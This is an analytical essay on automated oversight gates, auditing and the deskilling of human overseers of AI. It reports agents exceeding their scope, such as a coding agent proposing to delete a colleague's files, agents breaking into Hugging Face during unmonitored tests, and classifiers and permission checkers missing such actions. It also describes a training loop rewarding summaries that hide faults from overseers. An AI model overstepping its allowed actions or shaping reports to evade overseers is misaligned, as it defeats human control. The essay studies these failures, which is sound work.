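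Applicants may not know that software has scored them, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations are rare. The department treated the low count as a sign of safety without finding out how many violations it missed. That failure had little to do with automation, but an overseer can make the same mistake with a run-time monitor. New York's experience shows that a legal duty to audit can produce very little information if the audit is narrow, the employer decides whether it applies and nobody checks.

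### Who pays the evaluator

Who audits AI became a more pressing question in 2026, when six American companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

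The company under assessment may choose and pay its assessor, and an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to be agreeable. Companies still have a reasonable case for paying, because tests of advanced models are expensive, the developer controls access to them, and it seems fair that the business creating a risk should bear the cost. An unpaid evaluator may also depend on the company for access, a problem that came up when OpenAI chose its own investigators after the Hugging Face incident.

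Accountants have long dealt with this conflict. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns auditors about relying on one software vendor for most of their clients, letting the vendor set the fee as part of a package, and accepting deadlines that ignore how much work the audit needs. Each warning could apply to an AI evaluator that gets most of its work from one developer and has to finish before a launch date.

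The best evidence on whether it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid those auditors more for accuracy.

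Under the normal system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from factories no longer paying their own auditors. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than a model's capacity for harm, on which competent evaluators may disagree in good faith. Still, a regulator could assign AI evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests.

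### When checklists work

There is strong evidence from medicine that ticking boxes can be useful, though critics of checkbox auditing can make it sound useless. In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a programme in intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. Doctors had to follow five simple practices, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular disinfectant. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

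Surgery shows how much a checklist's effect depends on how people use it. In a 2009 study, Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a study of 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted surgical checklists, in most cases because the province required hospitals to report on checklist use. Nearly all the hospitals reported very high compliance, but the study found no significant improvement. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

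The two surgical studies are not perfectly comparable. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, and the first study had no separate control group, so other changes may have contributed to its results. But hospitals in the first study introduced the checklist with local leaders, training and observers, whereas Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance. A nurse can tick "team discussed the patient" even if no discussion took place.

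The Michigan programme had features that made staff less likely to tick boxes without doing the steps. The list contained a few actions already known to prevent a specific harm. A nurse watched the doctor and could stop the procedure if the doctor skipped a step. The units also counted infections independently of the checklist and saw their own results, so they could spot a high infection rate even when the checklists showed perfect compliance.

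Some known AI errors suit this kind of check, such as an agent with permissions it does not need or a test environment with an open route to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI had automated monitors but was not running them on the tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. An automated check that blocked any test without a working monitor would have addressed that gap without requiring deep judgement about the model. The check would have to send the monitor a trial signal and wait for the alert, because someone could tick "monitoring enabled" on a form while the monitor was switched off.

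## Loss of skill among overseers

People have to decide what an automated check should look for and notice when a passing result makes no sense. They may lose the skill to do this, or never acquire it, once software does most of the checking.

Loss of skill differs from complacency, because a complacent overseer can still judge the work once she looks closely. If a colleague tells the insurer's head of claims that something is wrong in the log of 76 wrong answers, she will pay attention within a minute. She has handled flood claims, so she will probably notice what 30 of the refusals have in common. A successor who has never handled one could read the same log with full attention and find each refusal reasonable. She might need months or years of work on claims to see the problem.

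### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that automation erodes the skills it depends on. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over work that operators had done by hand.

Her argument starts with how engineers divide the work. They automate whatever they can specify, which takes away the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

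Monitoring a plant gives an operator little practice in controlling it. When an experienced operator changes a plant's output, he makes a few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. He may not know whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. His judgement fades too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and develop it only by acting on it and seeing the results.

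When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

A company may not notice the loss for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

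Bainbridge based this on what psychologists knew about skill and memory, and did not measure how quickly operators got worse. Researchers have since tested whether experienced people lose skill when a machine helps them, and whether newcomers who use one from the start learn less.

### Experienced doctors

The best-known recent evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI to detect growths. The clinics then used the AI on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three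 months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

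But the clinics also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may search less thoroughly, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they had AI, though chance could explain the difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

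It is also doubtful that the doctors lost a skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it, which would be closer to complacency than to loss of skill. Fortune (2025) reported that the results surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who also attributed them partly to overreliance.

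A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
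|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same. But the trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. The inexperienced doctors were still learning their job, and on average about a year and a half passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm.

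The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it was probably a lapse of attention. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that experienced people lose skill by working with AI is therefore weak so far, but few researchers have looked for it, and none of these doctors went years without working unaided.

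### Learning with AI help

There is better evidence that newcomers learn less when they use AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

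Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that programmers who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, against 67 per cent for those who worked without it. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored lower at every level of experience, including seven years or more. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which overseers of AI-written code have to do. Shen and Tamkin, who ran the study, think the programmers without AI learned this by fixing their own mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with it.

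The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished fastest but averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, almost matching the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the task, but Shen and Tamkin note that skills ideally form over "months to years". Anthropic expects a larger effect from agents that need even less human involvement, but the experiment did not test such agents.

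Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American students 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The 9 per cent who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays at first, but this advantage had disappeared when they wrote essays unaided a week later.

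The two experiments gave people different reasons to learn. The programmers received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, while the students knew that their pay depended on their performance. An overseer who has five days to approve an update while also running a department is more like the programmers.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other experiments with similarly mixed results. In one, about 1,000 school pupils practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Pupils whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, 968 people improved considerably at expressing empathy when they practised with an AI system that assessed and guided them. Fan concludes that results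 depend on how the AI helps, probably because this determines how much of the thinking people still do. She adds that the studies are too small and specific to show whether AI is eroding skills across society.

Existing expertise may also offer some protection. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion essay, imagines a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses the instinct for noticing what a contract leaves out. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, did better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant. This fits Bainbridge's concern about the generation that never did the work by hand.

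### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In the August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the abilities that overseeing agents requires.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the user of an agent is trying to get her own work done while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and keeps prompting her for permission. So she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Since she now rarely looks for evidence or works through a problem herself, they argue, her critical skills decline. A beginner may never develop them. As she gets worse at judging the agent's work, she has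 to rely on shortcuts even more.

The slogan overstates the evidence. Much of the research behind it concerns people who used AI to do a task. Overseeing AI can also exercise a person's skills if it involves real investigation. An adjuster who works out why the assistant refused a flood claim may learn more than one who handles an ordinary claim by hand. The argument is more convincing for overseers who mostly click "approve".

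Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through which poor oversight could change the AI. Suppose a language model writes the insurer's one-page update summaries, and its developer trains it on whether overseers approve the updates. Hasty overseers approve 60 per cent of updates when the summary mentions the flood refusals and 95 per cent when it gives only the overall score, so training favours summaries that leave out the refusals. Careful overseers would open the log and reject the faulty update whichever summary they received, so training would not favour the omission. The loop can arise even if the developer does not want careless overseers, as long as it treats approval as a sign of good work.

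The evidence for the loop varies from step to step:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overseers approve work without the evidence that would expose a fault. | Good for programmers in a short experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. |
| Continued use of AI weakens overseers' ability to judge. | Mixed. Some newcomers learn less, but there is little sign that experts lose skill. |
| Developers treat approvals as a sign of success. | Partial. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by users' reactions, but how much hasty approvals affect training is unknown. |
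| Training then makes output easier to approve. | Indirect. Some chatbots agree with users more than other people do, and users prefer them. |
| Smoother output weakens overseers' judgement further. | Conjecture. |

Nobody has observed the whole loop in a deployed agent. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and describe only what could happen "if" developers count such approvals as success. They also note that developers are moving towards training models on feedback from other AI systems, which makes it harder to rely on people to correct a model's faults. But that trend would weaken the loop too, because fewer human approvals would be used in training.

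### Whether people adapt

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, companies that redesign oversight around today's difficulties will be solving a temporary problem.

They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. They also cite users' reports of fading attention and a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that better reasoning can make some errors worse, such as inventing tools that do not exist.

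The reports and brain recordings cover people who are still new to the technology, so they cannot show whether the effects will last. The difference between search engines and agents is a stronger point. People adapt by learning from their mistakes, and someone who approves an agent's faulty action may not discover the mistake, as they usually would after following a bad search result. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues did better after seeing their earlier results, whereas experience with agents had not helped on its own. The objection is therefore plausible for overseers who regularly learn what they missed, but much less so for those who see only whether an update passed.

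People can also do without some skills. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less as AI writes more of it, while understanding and diagnosing code will remain important. A company has to work out which skills its overseers need to judge the AI and which they needed only for the old job.

### What AI governance staff might lose

The concern is that automated gates take over much of the work that AI governance staff used to learn from. Researchers do not seem to have tracked the skills of these staff over time, so any conclusion about them has to be inferred from studies of doctors, programmers, students and plant operators.

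People who read hundreds of a model's outputs learn its usual mistakes and which confident answers to doubt. An adjuster at the insurer who has read many of the assistant's replies may recognise that "water damage, exclusion 4b" is the wrong reason to refuse a flood claim, even though it sounds official.

Writing tests teaches people how little a score can mean. For example, someone who has chosen past insurance claims to test a model knows how few of them involved floods. She has also decided what counts as a right answer and where to set the pass mark, so she is less likely to mistake either for a fact about the model.

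To trace a failure to its cause, an investigator has to work out whether 30 refusals are a coincidence or have a single cause, whether that cause lies in the model, its instructions or the data, and what else it might affect. She also learns which of her first guesses were wrong.

A new hire who has seen only dashboards would lack most of this. She could explain what 96.2 per cent measures and notice when it drops to 94. But she might not think to ask which claims make up the other 3.8 per cent, or know what to look for in the log if she had it. She could ask the data scientists for another test, but would struggle to judge whether it covered the right risk. Her predecessor approved updates from the same dashboard and may have seemed no more careful, but could draw on years of claims work when a number looked odd.

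The comparison with Bainbridge's operators is imperfect. Many AI governance staff never did the work that the AI now does, so they have no skill in it to lose. Knowledge of one model's quirks may also be out of date when the next version arrives. A new hire using a dashboard that covers fifty systems could learn to spot patterns that nobody would find by reading one system's outputs.

A company would also struggle to tell whether its overseers were losing skill. The Polish decline was discovered because the clinics still did some colonoscopies without AI and counted what the doctors found. The insurer has no comparable figure for its head of claims, and its updates would keep passing the automated checks whether or not she could still recognise a bad one.

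## The argument that automated gates erode understanding

Complacency, alert fatigue, checkbox auditing and loss of skill are separate worries about automated gates. Someone who thinks that gates make AI systems harder to oversee could combine them into one argument with five premises:

1. Overseeing capable AI models takes people who can recognise risks that nobody wrote a gate for.
2. People gain and keep this ability largely by checking AI systems themselves.
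3. Gates take that work away or reduce it to clicking "approve".
4. Companies do not give people other work that builds the same ability.
5. Losing the ability does more harm than the gates prevent.

If the first four premises are true, gates leave people understanding less, but it doesn't follow that anyone is worse off. The insurer's head of claims might know less about the claims assistant every year while the insurer's customers suffer fewer errors, because the gates catch more than she used to. Only the fifth premise makes the loss of understanding a reason to do without gates.

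### Risks that nobody wrote a gate for

The flood problem passed all of the insurer's automated checks because nobody had thought to write one for it. Automated checks on coding agents have similar gaps. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent carried out 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and for each task the researchers had a list of what it could legitimately change. The agents attempted 143 actions that went beyond these lists. Claude Code's checker approved 54 per cent of its own agent's attempts, Qwen Code's approved 80 per cent and Codex's 93 per cent.

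In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved. The user had not mentioned that only their own files were on the list. In 132 of the 143 mistakes, as in this one, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

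Stronger models did not reliably help. Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Telling the checkers the rules helped. In a repeat of the test, they approved 67 to 92 per cent of forbidden actions without the rules and 8 to 26 per cent with them. When the agents received the rules at the start, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

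A checker cannot enforce a rule that nobody has given it, however capable its model is. Somebody has to know that a colleague still needs those files. The experiment also shows how much a gate improves once that person writes the rule down. But the rules came from a benchmark, and a human reviewer new to the team would have missed them too. The results therefore support the need for people who know the business rather than for people in general.

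Perhaps only a few people need this ability. A company could employ specialists to look for unforeseen risks in every system and let everyone else rely on gates. That could work well for risks that come from the model, such as a tendency to hide mistakes. But finding the flood problem required someone who knew which policies cover floods, and a central team that tests fifty systems may not include such a person.

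A company could also give the job to AI, as *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes for programming. The paper argues that people who read AI-written code on a screen are badly placed to find its errors, and that keeping them in charge of every change causes delays without improving safety. It recommends that an independent AI agent review the code, and that people step in only if the agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

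An AI overseer does not have to stick to fixed criteria. A capable model that read the insurer's 76 wrong answers would probably notice the floods within seconds, and it would read the seventh log as closely as the first. But it is hard to know when the model is wrong. If it makes a confident mistake about a change that looks minor, neither condition for involving a person is met.

Claude Code's auto mode is an AI overseer already in wide use. A classifier built on a language model decides whether the agent may run a command. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. A quick first stage stops anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever was stopped.

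Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier's first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of them and wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and it warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

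Anthropic needed the 52 actions to understand its overseer this well. Each was an action that an employee had refused or that had attracted attention afterwards, so human judgement helped to supply the test for the software that was replacing human review. If employees stop looking at what agents do, the company will have fewer such cases to learn from. A second AI could search for the overseer's mistakes, but somebody would then have to understand that AI too.

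The first premise is therefore true of a company but not of every overseer in it. With good AI overseers, few people may need the ability, and much of their expertise may be about how the AI overseers fail.

### Learning by checking

Bainbridge argued that operators who stop running a plant lose their feel for it, and some experiments have found that newcomers learn less when AI does their work. Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of a company's software, is closer to what AI overseers do. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that teams review code mainly to find defects, but that reviews also spread knowledge and keep colleagues aware of each other's work. The paper warns that a junior developer who asks a chatbot to explain a change, instead of discussing it with the colleague who wrote it, may miss these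 other benefits.

Some developers think this is already happening. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed, 50 per cent agreed that it was now less valuable for learning new ways to write code, and 28 per cent disagreed. These developers may be learning the same things from AI assistants instead, which would make review less valuable for learning without making them less skilled.

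In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a theory of how AI affects code review. They used language models to help analyse 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. They suggest, as propositions to test, that reading code closely builds reviewers' knowledge and skill and that automated review weakens both. The theory is based on what programmers believe about their work, and programmers who write blog posts about code review may not be typical.

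All of this evidence concerns people who read the work and think about it, but a lot of the checking that gates replace is much more superficial.

### The auto mode experiment

Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands one by one. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the change. Its main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study and who worked in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

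Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was different, so nothing dangerous could run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic compared the answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands. The published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
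|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers would probably have added more if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, but they tended to miss the same commands. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed.

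Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during sessions, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less after seeing many harmless ones. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

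The testers became worse after 50 requests, which suggests that approving requests does not keep people's judgement sharp. This counts against the second premise, at least for this kind of checking. It also counts against the third, because a gate that replaces such approvals removes very little real scrutiny.

But the experiment measured whether testers caught dangerous commands, not what they understood. A tester who approved a dangerous command might have known exactly what it would do if she had read it. Fatigue from a session may also be gone by the next morning, but a loss of skill would not be. To find out whether auto mode leaves people knowing less, Anthropic would have had to ask testers what the agent had done and what it might do next, then compare the answers of those who approved each command with the answers of those who used auto mode.

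Anthropic also sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted file. Developers may take more care with their own work, though Anthropic's usage figures give little sign of this. Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, up from 93 per cent in an earlier count, but the high rate is weak evidence by itself because most requests are probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

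Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the difference does not show that auto mode made the sessions safer.

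People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant for a day. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones.

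This test was easier. The requests were in plain language, more than a third of them should have been refused, and all 18 took little more than two minutes. Mistakes were also harder to define. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but they may have wanted it to call. People can evidently do much better than 13.6 per cent when they get few requests and can understand them. Anthropic's figure applies to long coding sessions full of technical commands, where companies also most want to use automated gates.

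The second premise is plausible for investigation, such as working out why a model refused a claim, although the evidence comes mostly from short experiments and opinions. It is probably false for routine approval of single actions.

### Approval boards for software changes

Companies had people approve software changes long before they had AI agents. Many large organisations send important changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team, which approves or rejects them. If such boards prevent failures, then replacing human approval with software could lead to more failures, even when the approvers seem far removed from the work.

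The best-known evidence is from *Accelerate* (2019), a survey-based report by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Extra approvals were also associated with slower and larger releases, which are more likely to cause trouble.

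A survey like this cannot establish causation. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals in response to failures, so poor performance may lead to boards as well as result from them. Its measure of performance also includes speed, which a board that meets every two weeks reduces almost by definition. The finding about failed changes matters more here, because boards exist to prevent failures.

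*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has data on the outcomes of more than a million individual changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms' review boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes.

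Major changes are harder to get right, so they might have failed even more often without the boards. A board that never rejects anything may also make teams prepare better. Still, the FCA questioned whether boards were an effective safeguard, and suggested that many of them mainly coordinated changes without testing whether they were sound.

The FCA found proportionally fewer incidents at firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year, and at firms that used a wide range of technical and business knowledge to judge what a change might affect. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a later survey in which sending every change to a board was not associated with fewer failures, but effective change management was associated with more reliable systems.

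DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests as an explanation that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. It recommends that close colleagues review each change with the help of automated tests, while the board coordinates teams and weighs larger trade-offs.

The insurer's head of claims, who reads a one-page summary and presses one of two buttons, is more like a change board than a colleague who reads the code. If software pressed the button for her, the company might lose little understanding, because she could press it without understanding the model. The company would lose more if software also replaced the adjuster who tries out each new model on a few old claims.

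### What people do once a gate takes over

The third premise holds only if people who no longer have to check every action do less checking overall. Users of coding agents seem to shift at least some of their attention elsewhere. Anthropic found that users reject only 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of plans, which outline the work before Claude Code starts it. Users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the two figures are not directly comparable as measures of vigilance. But a plan gives users something to think about, and an automated gate for single commands still leaves them to decide whether to approve it.

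People seem to supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Unlike approving an action, interrupting the agent requires the user to have noticed a problem.

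Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they oversee agents:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupting or redirecting the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| Checking the result afterwards | 52.3% |
| Setting limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Letting the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
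| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |

Respondents could choose several answers, and many evidently watch some tasks closely and leave others alone. A third admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about the requests at first but "stopped caring" because they were so similar. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

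Gates may also lead people to ask harder questions. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 per cent of developers agreed that their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. More than half said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. If AI governance changed in the same way, the head of claims would spend less time on missing documents and more on whether the test covered the right kinds of claim.

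This is the best objection to the third premise, but the survey also shows why the benefit may not last. AI had increased the number and size of changes developers had to review, and interviewees said this led to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help them review did not find it any easier to keep up. The time a gate saves can be used up by having more changes to review. The survey also relied on self-reports, and developers can believe they are thinking about design when they are mostly skimming.

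Gates therefore remove approvals, but overseers sometimes still investigate. How much they investigate depends largely on how much work the company gives each of them.

### Whether companies replace the lost work

The fourth premise is that a company that automates its checks gives people nothing else to learn from. Some organisations have done this deliberately. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company whose management told developers to double their output with AI, after which AI review largely replaced human review. They also quote the software company StrongDM, which tells its agents that people must not review code.

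Other companies seem to be doing the opposite. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed accounts from software engineers at large companies and found that engineers often spend the time AI saves in writing code on auditing and verifying it. The developers in Newman and colleagues' study rated organisational support, including time and resources for review, among the most helpful responses to the pressure. Companies can evidently provide this support, though the ratings don't measure how many do.

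Agarwal and colleagues examined changes to public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that in mid-2025, projects accepted more than half of agent-written changes without human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14 per cent, roughly the same as for changes written by people. The projects seem to have trusted agents too much at first and then corrected themselves.

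There are reasons to doubt this optimistic conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to look at 40.1 per cent of agent-written changes; the corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5 per cent. Independent review of agents' work looks better or worse than review of people's work depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

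An engineer who uses her saved hours to rerun the agent's own tests may learn only that the tests pass. These figures also all concern programming, where a bug often shows up within days. Companies get no such quick warning when their AI governance staff stop learning, so they have less reason to change course.

The fourth premise describes a choice that some companies make but that automation does not require. The evidence does not show how common this choice is among teams that oversee AI.

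### Familiar and novel faults

Even if gates reduce understanding, they may prevent more harm than that understanding would have. Suppose, for example, that in one year an AI agent at the insurer attempts 100 familiar faults, which someone has written gates for, and 5 novel ones. The gates catch 89 of the familiar faults and none of the novel ones. People approving every action by hand would catch 14 of the familiar faults and 2 of the novel ones.

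The numbers for familiar faults roughly match Anthropic's experiment, but those for novel faults are hypothetical because nobody has measured how many novel faults people catch in practice. The figure of two in five is close to the rate at which programmers resolved silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but those programmers were examining short pieces of code, not clicking through requests.

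If a familiar fault does one unit of harm and a novel fault does *k* units, the gate prevents 89 units and people prevent 14 + 2*k*. People alone do better only if

14 + 2*k* > 89, or *k* > 37.5.

A novel fault would therefore have to be more than 37.5 times as harmful as a familiar one. A badly worded letter is unlikely to be that harmful, but the flood problem could easily be. If a familiar fault is a mistaken promise that costs the insurer $2,000, a novel fault would have to cost more than $75,000. Wrongly refusing 300 flood claims would reach that amount at $250 each. An overseer who worries mainly about rare disasters could reasonably prefer people to gates if she had to choose.

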